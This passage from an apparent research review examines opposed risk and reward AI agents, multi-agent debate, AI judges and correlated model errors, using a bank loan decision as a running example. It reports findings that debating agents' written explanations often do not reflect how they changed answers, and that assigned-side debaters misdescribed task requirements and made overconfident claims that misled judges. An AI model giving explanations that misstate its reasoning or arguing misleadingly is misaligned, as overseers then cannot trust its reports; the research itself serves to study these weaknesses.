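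These labels don't follow from the formula. It can be rearranged as *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that answers 70 for success and 40 for failure has the same skew, +10, as one that answers 40 for success and 70 for failure. An optimistic model that rates success 10 points too high and failure 10 points too low has a skew of zero. The skew measures how much a model inflates whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama come close to this interpretation when they attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation" of both outcomes.

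For six models, they published average answers to each kind of question, which allow a fairer comparison. The last column below averages the answer about success with 100 minus the answer about failure.

| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
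| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Once the effects of wording cancel out, the six models' results are within about five points of one another. "Pessimistic" Sonnet predicts success slightly more often than "optimistic" Gemini Pro 3.1. It is impossible to tell whether all six models' predictions are too optimistic or too pessimistic, because nobody knows how the scenarios would have turned out.

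The wording effect is still a real error, and an opposed pair could remove it. Suppose a model's neutral reading of a loan file puts the probability of default at 0.20, but the model adds 0.05 to whichever outcome the question names. A single agent that estimates only the chance of default answers 0.25, and the bank turns away a borrower at the break-even point. If a risk agent estimates default and a reward agent estimates repayment, they answer 0.25 and 0.85. The second figure implies a default probability of 0.15, so the average is 0.20. The pair has corrected an error that the designer didn't introduce. But one neutral agent that answered both questions would do just as well, and if the model inflates one outcome more than the other, half the difference remains in the average.

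An even simpler remedy is to state the success rate in the scenario. When a scenario included it, every model repeated the rate and the skew was zero. A bank that includes the past default rate for similar borrowers in the file may therefore remove much of the problem before any debate starts.

The size of the skew depends heavily on the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after this training. It lowered the skew in all five Qwen models tested (from Alibaba) and raised it in all four Llama models (from Meta). For example, Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, and Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. Two copies of the same model will therefore share a skew, though it may differ between models from different companies.

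Added context can move an estimate much further than the skew does. One favourable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. If that held for loan files, a reward agent's sentence would move the estimate more than a risk agent's. The test doesn't establish this, because the sentences weren't matched for strength. In five models tested in English, estimates also moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons as the evidence strengthened. A judge with this weakness could become more willing to lend as the case against a loan grew stronger.

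Asking models for a recommendation gives different results again. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. Six had negative skews, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. But Llama 3.3 70B's skew of −69.6 means its two ratings added up to only about 30, so on average it advised against both acting and not acting. A bank using such a model could be advised against both making a loan and refusing it.

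### Risk attitudes from task to task

A probability estimate doesn't show how much risk a model will accept. To separate the two, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). The danger rating corresponds to the estimate of *p* in the loan example, and the link between rating and decision corresponds to the cut-off.

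They fitted a curve *E*(*x*) for the expected decision at each level of perceived danger *x*, with *x* rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The participant's risk attitude is the area under this curve, which is also its average height. To get a high score, a participant has to act more boldly than others who see the same danger, so acting boldly because they see little danger is not enough.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as it was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Sun and colleagues excluded it when they reported perfect agreement. Excluding an outlier after seeing the results is usually a bad sign, but chance is unlikely to explain the agreement among the other five. If the rankings were random, the probability that some five of the six models would rank in the same order in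 all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400. A bank could therefore learn something about most of these models' attitudes to risk from other tasks, though it would have been badly wrong about Grok 4.

The models also fell within a narrower range than the people, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how companies train the models. That may be right, but six models would probably span a narrower range than 100 people anyway.

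Models also show stable differences in poker. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em in 30 sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, played about 18% to 23%. Poker isolates risk attitude less cleanly than the danger ratings do, since a model that folds too often may just be underrating its cards.

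When the six models played poker at one table, GPT-5.4, already the boldest, played and raised more often, while Gemini, one of the most cautious, did both less often. The other four didn't change significantly. Poker players compete for the same chips, so they are more like debaters trying to win over a judge than partners with a shared result. Opposed risk and reward agents with an incentive to win might also move further apart than their designers intended.

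At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands and Gemini won 8%. These figures don't prove that bold play made money, because they leave out what each model lost in the hands it didn't win. Gemini's play hardly changed as the stakes rose, but most models became more careful, playing fewer hands when the big blind, a forced bet, increased from 10 to 200 chips and everyone still started with 1,000.

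How a model responds to the presentation of a gamble depends partly on its type. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 models with those of people and with the choices that give the highest average payoff. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came closer to the highest-payoff choices. Their answers changed little with the order of the options or with whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were sensitive to both, and they also chose differently when they saw a record of past results instead of stated probabilities. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. If a bank runs its risk and reward agents on a conversational model, the layout of the loan file is likely to affect the decision, whatever roles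 the bank assigns them.

### Unequal effects of opposite prompts

The words "bold" and "cautious" may not slant a model's decisions by equal amounts. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles such as a 5% chance of $100,000. A higher total score means a greater appetite for risk. They tested each model with neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts.

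Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6 with the neutral prompt, 42.2 with the aggressive one and 14.7 with the cautious one. The midpoint of the last two is 28.4, so an opposed pair would lean 2.8 points towards risk. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7, 44.6 and 15.9, which gives a lean of 7.5 points. The midpoint was above the neutral score in five of the six models, partly because the test has a minimum score of 13. A model that starts at 22.7 can fall by less than 10 points but rise by more than 20.

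These questionnaire answers come from small models and may not predict what an agent does with a loan. But they suggest an easy check, which is to run each agent alone on the same cases and see whether the two roles move the agents equally far from the neutral answer. Wang and colleagues found that prompts were good for qualitative rather than precise adjustment, and that further training on choices matching a target risk attitude gave more reliable control.

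### Bold and cautious agents on one path

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* reports a foraging experiment in which agents with different risk attitudes share the consequences. Okada, Garg and colleagues adapted a game that 764 people had played in a study by Deng, Garg and Mobbs. Nine locations lie in a line leading towards a predator, and attacks become more likely closer to it. Location *L* earns a player *L*² points, from 1 at the first to 81 at the last, but a player who is attacked loses 10 points instead of earning any. Players have to learn the probabilities of attack from experience, separately for a more dangerous predator and a less dangerous one.

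Suppose the predator attacks 15% of the time at location 3 and 40% of the time at location 6. The average payoffs are

location 3: 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 10 = 6.2

location 6: 0.60 × 36 − 0.40 × 10 = 17.6

A player who stays near the start is safe but gives up a lot of points.

Each player first chose alone for 120 rounds and then with a partner for 60. In the paired rounds, each player predicted the other's choice and then chose privately. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices, and both received the same result. Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* points out that a player who doesn't want to compromise can offset the partner's expected choice. For instance, a player who wants location 5 and expects the partner to choose 8 can choose 2. Any rule that averages opposed agents' answers gives them the same reason to exaggerate.

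The 800 agents in the main experiment were all copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a conversational model, with one of three short descriptions in their prompts. The "risky" agents were told to lean towards the bolder option, and the "neutral" ones to weigh risk and safety about equally. The "averse" agents were told, oddly for that label, to believe that the best choice has the highest average payoff and to weigh gains and losses evenly. Okada and colleagues chose this prompt because agents given it behaved cautiously. Agents with openly cautious prompts never left location 1, which made them useless for studying compromise. On their own, the averse agents earned the least, at 7.7 points per round, despite being told to favour the highest average payoff. The neutral agents earned 12.1 and the risky ones 14.7.

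The researchers made 100 pairs of each of four combinations. The table adds 50 pairs of agents that had no description at all.

| Pair | Average choice alone | Average choice when paired | Joint location | Points per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and risky | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.07 | 15.7 | 56% |
| Risky and neutral | 5.80 | 5.76 | 5.98 | 15.8 | 44% |
| Risky and averse | 5.21 | 5.67 | 5.86 | 15.9 | 42% |
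| Averse and neutral | 3.72 | 4.14 | 4.30 | 11.5 | 26% |
| No description | 4.26 | 4.01 | 4.19 | 11.4 | 23% |

Across the whole experiment, averse agents alone averaged location 3.11 and risky agents alone 7.18, with a midpoint of about 5.15. For the agents in the risky and averse pairs, the midpoint was 5.21, but these pairs ended up at 5.86. Some of this apparent bias towards risk came from the rules of the game, which rounded the midpoint of two choices up to a whole location. If one agent chose 3 and the other 6, both went to 5. Rounding accounts for the 0.19 between the agents' average choice of 5.67 and their joint location of 5.86. The remaining 0.46 came from changes in what the agents chose.

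Those changes probably helped. The risk-neutral optimum, the location with the highest average payoff, depends on the predator, and the table's averages combine both predators, so they locate it only roughly. Still, pairs at about 4.3 earned 11.5 points per round, pairs at 5.86 earned 15.9, and the payoff was almost flat between 5.86 and 7.07. The mixed pairs had therefore moved towards the best average payoff, and a principal who wanted the highest average would not call that a bias. They also earned as much as pairs of two risky agents, with a quarter fewer attacks.

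The opposed pairs also beat a single neutral agent, which is the comparison that matters to the designer of such a system. Neutral agents working alone chose location 4.45 on average and earned 12.1 points. The pairs' average choice was 1.41 locations higher. Of that difference, 0.76 came from the prompts, because the risky description moved agents further from the neutral position than the averse one did. The agents' adjustments to each other added 0.46 and rounding added 0.19. More than half of the difference was therefore an accident of how unequally the two prompts shifted the agents. The higher choice earned more because the neutral agents were too cautious for this game. If the best location had been 3, the same prompts would have moved the decision away from it.

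Working in pairs did not by itself improve results. Agents with no description earned 11.6 points per round alone and 11.4 in pairs. The paired agents were copies that began with nearly the same, overly cautious attitude to risk. Because they shared this error, neither moved the other towards taking more risk, and they either stayed as cautious as they were or became slightly more so.

### Compromise without reciprocity

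People in the game also compromised, but differently. The figures below come from the researchers' statistical model and cover all pairs. In each pair, the more cautious and the bolder partner were identified only by their choices.

| | Cautious partner moves forward | Bold partner moves back | Average effect on the pair's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| Agents | 0.67 | 0.36 | +0.15 |

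The bolder partner compromised more in human pairs, while the cautious partner did so in agent pairs. Pairing raised the average payoff by 1.4 points per round for people and 2.4 for agents. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, an earlier account of the human study, reports that compromise improved results for risk-averse people in particular. For them, as for the cautious agents, moving towards a bolder partner was often a good choice in itself.

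People also responded to each other from one round to the next. When partners were four locations apart, the model predicts that a person would move about 1.5 locations closer in the next round, but an agent only 0.3. People also tended to concede after seeing their partner concede. Okada and colleagues did not detect this tendency in the agents, whose estimated response was about a ninth of the human one and was consistent with zero.

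They also estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's expected choice, where 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means copying them. People averaged 0.34 and agents 0.21, but the agents in the risky and averse pairs averaged 0.12. The weight was zero or negative for 42% of all agents, compared with 22% of people. Much of the apparent compromise between the agents may therefore have come from each one separately discovering that a middle location paid better. This is a good way to improve in a game with regular feedback, but a pair that reviews one loan gets no feedback before it decides, so it may not show the same movement.

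After each round, the players also divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, and people with a stronger bias of this kind compromised less. The agents had a weaker version of the bias, but it no longer predicted how much an agent compromised once the researchers controlled for the distance between partners. The agents split responsibility equally on 74% of rounds, so an auditor would learn very little by asking such agents which of them had shaped a decision.

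All of these agents ran on the same model and exchanged only numbers. Two agents that could explain why they expected an attack might have corrected each other faster, or persuaded each other to make the same mistake.

### A bold and a cautious role in one model

When one model holds both roles, the roles produce no separate choices to compare with the result. The models in *Silent Arbitration* seldom stated the conflict between their roles unless asked. Lee and colleagues also found that 36% of ordinary answers mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and 42% gave no sign of any.

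The bold risk-taker in this experiment is "drawn to high-stakes bets with large upside", while the cautious risk-avoider prefers a modest certain outcome to a large uncertain one. The tasks came from a questionnaire about risk-taking in different parts of life. The AI judge classed 660 of this pair's answers as compromises. Their average score was −0.20, slightly on the bold side, but 75% of them were exactly at the midpoint, so the lean came from the other 25%.

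Other pairs of roles leaned in directions unrelated to risk. Compromises between a buyer and a seller favoured the buyer 62% of the time and the seller 7%. Those between a precise analyst and a plain-speaking explainer favoured the explainer 45% of the time and the analyst 2%. There is no general rule that a model asked to balance two roles will favour the bolder one or the one named first. Across all eight pairs, the role named first was favoured in only 52.5% of the answers that favoured either role.

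For the bold and cautious pair, however, the order mattered more than usual. A designer could cancel the effect of order by running every prompt in both orders and averaging the results. But the two scores given earlier for this pair average −0.23, which is still on the bold side, so the model's own lean would remain.

The form of the answer was even easier to change than its direction. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model both roles: naming them together, describing them one after the other, and merging their traits without naming either. Describing them separately produced more answers that set out both views, while merging them produced more one-sided answers. For the bold and cautious pair, an average of about 52% of answers would have had to change category to turn one method's mix of answer types into another's. Small changes in wording shifted the mix by only about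 3% across all eight pairs. A bank that wants to see both cases should therefore ask for them separately, though this doesn't guarantee a balanced recommendation.

The evidence for a bold lean is weaker than for the buyer's advantage. The researchers could check the AI judge against the prices in the buyer and seller answers, but they had no such measure for boldness, so that result depends on a language model's reading of the text. In a trial on 120 answers, five candidate judges agreed fairly well on which way an answer leaned (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on whether it was a compromise at all (0.62). The five models tested were small or mid-sized, and each answered a single prompt in English. Their answers without any role were not always at the midpoint, so the two roles may not explain all of the lean.

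## Experiments on accuracy and shared errors

The mixed pairs in the foraging game earned more partly because one prompt happened to work better than the other, so their higher payoff doesn't prove that opposition corrects mistakes. Questions with known answers test this more directly. Most such tests use consensus debate among copies of one model, which shows what happens to a shared error when the agents can revise their answers.

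### Agreement among copies

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) put 2,400 questions to groups of three agents, all copies of one model, and repeated the test with three small open models. A third of the questions concerned knowledge and reasoning, a third moral judgement, and a third safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Of the 2,400 questions, 1,700 had a reference answer. Each agent first answered alone, then in each of three further rounds read the other two agents' latest responses and answered again.

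Agents that debate also use more computation than agents that answer once. Batra and colleagues therefore ran a control called reflection, in which each agent goes through the same number of rounds but sees only its own previous response. Any difference between debate and reflection must come from reading the other agents' responses.

| Model | Accuracy: debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection | Split groups that adopted their first majority's answer |
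|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

The gain over a simple vote is about one point, and Llama's half-point gain could be due to chance. The first two columns leave out questions on which any agent gave an unreadable answer. Such answers were most common before the debate, so counting them as wrong would have overstated the benefit of debate. The last column covers groups that began split 2–1 and ended unanimous.

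The rise in unanimous mistakes could cost a bank more than the extra point of accuracy earns it. A bank might send split decisions to a loan officer and act on unanimous ones without review. If debate then turns a 2–1 mistake into a 3–0 mistake, accuracy stays the same, but the loan officer has no chance to catch the mistake.

On 600 of the questions, the agents continued for twelve rounds. Batra and colleagues measured how strongly the agents' successes and failures were correlated and converted this into an effective number of independent voters. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for reflecting agents. These figures correspond to correlations of at least 0.90 with debate and at most 0.38 with reflection. After the twelve rounds, between 94% and 99% of the debating groups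 were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

Debate made the three agents almost interchangeable but hardly changed their accuracy, so a bank that treated their agreement as three separate opinions would be counting one opinion three times. Losing independence isn't bad in itself, because the agents' results would also have moved together if debate had led all three to the right answer on nearly every question.

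In the same experiments, Batra and colleagues also tested how early an agent switches answers. For each response in which an agent switched, they went back to the point where it had read the latest messages but written nothing, and forced it to answer there. On Qwen, this forced answer already matched the new answer in 65.4% of switches made in debate, but only 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left Qwen's 43-point gap between debate and reflection roughly intact, while inserting reasoning about a different question cut it to 5 points.

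Some gap is expected, because a debating agent can already see the new answer, while a reflecting agent has to work it out. Even so, about half or more of the changes in debate were predictable before the agent wrote any argument for them. A loan officer shouldn't assume that the explanation under a revised recommendation describes how the agent reached it.

However, the agents did respond to the arguments they read. Showing Qwen only a peer's reasoning, without the final answer, multiplied the odds that it would adopt the peer's answer by 3.7, compared with 1.8 for the answer alone. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, without changing a word, also multiplied the odds in the text's favour by between 2.1 and 3.7, depending on the model. Describing the source as having a strong rather than a poor track record had more influence than describing it as a professor rather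 than a member of the public. Batra and colleagues didn't test labels such as "optimist" and "pessimist", but these may well lead a judge to weigh the two cases differently.

Results on accuracy were less favourable in older experiments. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports tests of ten three-agent groups on three sets of questions. Some groups were copies of one model and others mixed different models. After two rounds of debate, the accuracy of the majority answer had fallen in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on everyday reasoning. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3 to 5 points on every set, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point. With standard errors of around 2 points, many of the individual changes could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain so many losses.

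*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025; first titled *When Debate Fails*) offers an explanation for such losses. The researchers used strategic games in which the best move can be calculated. One was Fibonacci Nim, where players take objects from a pile, up to twice as many as the opponent just took. For each position, they sampled a model's move 20 times, held three rounds of debate, and checked how often the agents chose each move afterwards. Every move that the model had initially chosen more than half the time became more common, whether it was the best move or a losing one.

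Their model of this is simple. Let *p*₀ be the share of agents that favour a move at the start and *p* the share that favour it now. Two agents meet. If both favour the move, they keep it. If only one does, the pair adopts it with probability *p*₀. The share in the next round is therefore

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*p*₀

A wrong answer that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.65, then 0.69, then 0.74. A right answer that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.26 over the same three rounds, whereas the martingale model would leave it at 0.40 on average. Only an answer that starts at exactly 0.50 stays there. The formula leaves out the quality of the argument, yet its curve still fitted the observed changes closely. However, the fit covers only one game and can't prove that popularity alone determines who changes their answer.

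Oh and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. Each agent first restates the problem and writes down what it knows about winning strategies. The agents then write different prompts for themselves, so that they approach the position from different angles, and debate. The first step alone raised the share of best moves from 40% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to 46% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It raised GPT-4o's share from 41% to 47%, no better than an ordinary instruction to think step by step, and did not improve the small Qwen3-4B's share. The full method won 19% more often than standard debate.

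Much of the benefit therefore came before the agents exchanged any messages. The first step reduces the shared error by making a model use knowledge it already has. A bank could have both agents write down how borrowers of this kind usually fail before they take sides, but this would not tell either agent that the borrower had lost its largest customer.

### Two sides and a judge

An opposed pair can't drift into agreement in this way, because its instructions require the agents to argue opposite sides. Its accuracy depends instead on whether the judge can tell which side is right.

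The first encouraging results with language models came from experiments that hid the evidence from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that only the debaters could read. According to *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), weaker judges reached 76% accuracy, well above their accuracy after hearing a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic that same year. When judges could see the same material as the debaters, those who heard a debate weren't consistently more accurate than those who answered the question directly.

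These experiments compared debate with a weak alternative, a single adviser. The experimenters usually made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this is the condition in which judges did worse with an adviser than with a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more. Debate's advantage over such an adviser shows that a second agent protects a judge from persuasive arguments for a wrong answer. It does not show whether two advocates do better than a neutral agent, and a bank that already uses a neutral agent needs that comparison.

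Two experiments with human judges have since confirmed the protective effect. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged the truth of claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

The other test, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The study was designed so that about half of the judges would start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The debate group started ten points lower, which may explain some of its larger gain. The study's five human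 experiments involved 507 people, or about a hundred each, so chance could have had a large effect on the results. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

These debaters helped their judges even though they were copies of one model, as opposed agents often are. They knew more about the subject than the judges did, and one of them always defended the truth. The loan officer is in a similar position only if the agents have found something the officer hasn't and one of them is defending it.

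AI judges in the same study gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they presumably had less to learn from the true case and more correct answers to lose to the false one. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. On panels of similar AI judges, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a wrong minority did. On mixed panels, judges in a wrong minority switched more often.

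Debate with assigned sides did worst in a test that resembles the review of a loan file. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* tested pairs of different models on finding mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. The first debater's model also served as the judge. The researchers compared assigned-side debate and consensus debate with a collaborative version, in which each agent still argues for its own view but must support its claims with quotations and concede the points the other gets right. The table gives the average F2 score for each format, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms.

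| Judge and first debater | Second debater | Better agent alone | Assigned sides | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
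| Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Assigned sides scored below the better single agent in all six pairs, and also did so on F1, a score that treats the two kinds of error more evenly. In the transcripts, debaters misdescribed the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and judges let real mistakes pass. The first two rows involve the same two models in swapped positions. The swap changes the assigned-side score by 24 points but hardly affects the collaborative score. If a bank chose assigned sides, its results would depend heavily on which model it used as the judge.

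Part of the gap arises because the collaborative version skips the debate if both agents start with the same answer, while the assigned-side version makes one of them attack an answer that both believe. Letting the assigned-side version skip these debates too improved its results, but it still did worse than the collaborative version on every pair. Risk and reward agents are also assigned sides, so when both would privately refuse the loan, the reward agent still has to argue for it, and a weak judge may believe that argument.

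More argument lowered accuracy in an assigned-side debate between two small models on school mathematics, from 88.4% with a budget of 4 model calls to 47.4% with 8. The paper's theory allows for such failures. If debaters care only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information about the truth. A perfectly rational judge would ignore such messages and lose nothing, but real judges don't ignore them.

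A critic that is free to agree works better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a coding or logic problem and defend its solution. A second copy of the model then agreed or disagreed, giving reasons, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with an honest adviser defending its own solution without a critic. In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 (or 7 for one of them with a simpler prompt). In the other two it made no difference.

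In the successful pairings, the critic passed the earlier test of classifying cases better than the judge does alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two failures, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can suggest such a rule but are too few to establish it. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, which is the kind of help a lender wants from a risk agent, and it had little effect on how often they rejected right ones.

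Debate therefore helps a judge more than a single adviser does when that adviser may be both wrong and persuasive. It helps more than having no adviser when the debaters know or can work out something the judge can't, and the judge can verify what they point to. Opposed agents that use the same file and model as the judge don't meet either of these last two requirements very well, though they may still save the judge some searching.

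### Disagreement that reaches the decision

If consensus debate suppresses correct minorities, one remedy is to protect disagreement that arises on its own rather than assign agents to disagree. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to ordinary consensus debate. Between rounds, another language model reads all the responses and passes on those that differ most from one another and from the majority. It can't rewrite them. Each agent also sees the previous vote and a score for how certain each response was. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions with four agents.

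| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

On one arithmetic problem, two of three agents answered 117 and the third correctly answered 124. Ordinary debate produced the final answer 117, while filtered debate produced 124.

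The disagreement filter may account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two debate rounds, which gives debate an advantage over a single vote. They also tried a filter that keeps *similar* answers. On arithmetic with the 3B model, ordinary debate scored 46.3%, the filter for similar answers 73.0%, and the filter for disagreement 79.7%. So about four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on disagreement, and the last 7 points are close to the variation between runs. All the models were small, and larger ones may handle a crowded prompt better.

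Stronger evidence comes from a case where the records themselves conflict. Debating agents often draw on a shared memory, and when two stored facts conflict, most memory systems discard one before any agent sees it. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested showing the agents both facts instead. For each of 122 questions about long conversations, they planted a false fact in the memory, dated 30 days after the true one so that a rule favouring recent entries would select the false one. Three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, then debated for two rounds before a judge.

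The final answers scored 0.116 for overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the memory passed on only the fact it had selected. The score rose to 0.456 when it passed on the conflicting facts with their sources, and the number of final answers that repeated the planted lie fell from 22 to 7. The debate procedure was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from the information available to the agents.

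In the first version of this experiment, the gain on poisoned questions was only 0.084. The search returned so few records that most of the planted contradictions never reached the agents, and the large gain appeared after the researchers raised the limit on how many records it returned. They reported both results, along with several failures. A filter meant to keep lies out of the memory made the answers worse, because the lies mentioned only familiar names and looked more credible than true facts that introduced new ones. Giving the agents the full conversations still worked better than any of the memory systems.

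A loan file can contain the same kind of conflict. One record might show a supply contract with the largest customer, and a later one the customer's insolvency notice. If the software that prepares the file keeps only one of them, neither the risk agent nor the reward agent will mention the other, however vigorously they debate. Fixing that software would probably improve accuracy more than refining the agents' instructions.

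### Different models instead of different roles

Copies of one model share its mistakes whatever their roles, so one alternative is to use different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much this helps with Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

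By the formula for effective voters, two copies of a model then count as 1.05 independent agents, two different models as 1.26, and thirty different models as 1.65. Using different models therefore removes some shared error, but even a large panel of them counts as fewer than two independent agents.

In the same data, nearly all of the correlation comes from errors that a model repeats on the same question. Once the researchers subtracted the model's usual error on each question, the remaining random noise was almost uncorrelated between its answers. Varying the wording through role prompts can't do much to reduce the repeated errors.

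Larger commercial models may be no more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. This comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong at once. If two ideal forecasters both give a borrower an 18% chance of default and the borrower defaults, both will be off by 0.82 even though neither made a mistake.

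Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, since the right answer doesn't depend on luck. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

It is less clear whether buying the agents from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, are more likely to make the same mistake. But among the small models that made Fermi estimates, those from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. The 2025 study also finds that errors overlap more among more accurate models. If that continues, a bank that upgrades both of its agents will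 get fewer errors from each, but the two will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

Different models sometimes catch each other's mistakes. In the error-detection experiments, a judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. This is a generous upper limit, because even two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would halve their errors with such a judge.

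The debates achieved only a little of this potential. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B score about 82 alone, and over ten runs collaborative debate between them beat the better one by 2 to 3 points. At the same cost, repeated answers from a single model and repeated votes between the two both levelled off below that, so the gain required both a different model and an exchange of evidence. Collaborative debate with the somewhat weaker DeepSeek-R1, which scores 74 alone, raised Llama's score from 82 to 85 but did not improve GPT-4o-mini's. Mistral Small scores only 55 alone, and most of its debates either left the stronger model's score unchanged or lowered it.

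*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* shows that a weak partner can also hurt a consensus debate. Each cell shows the percentage of majority answers that were correct before and after debate.

| Group | Everyday reasoning | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
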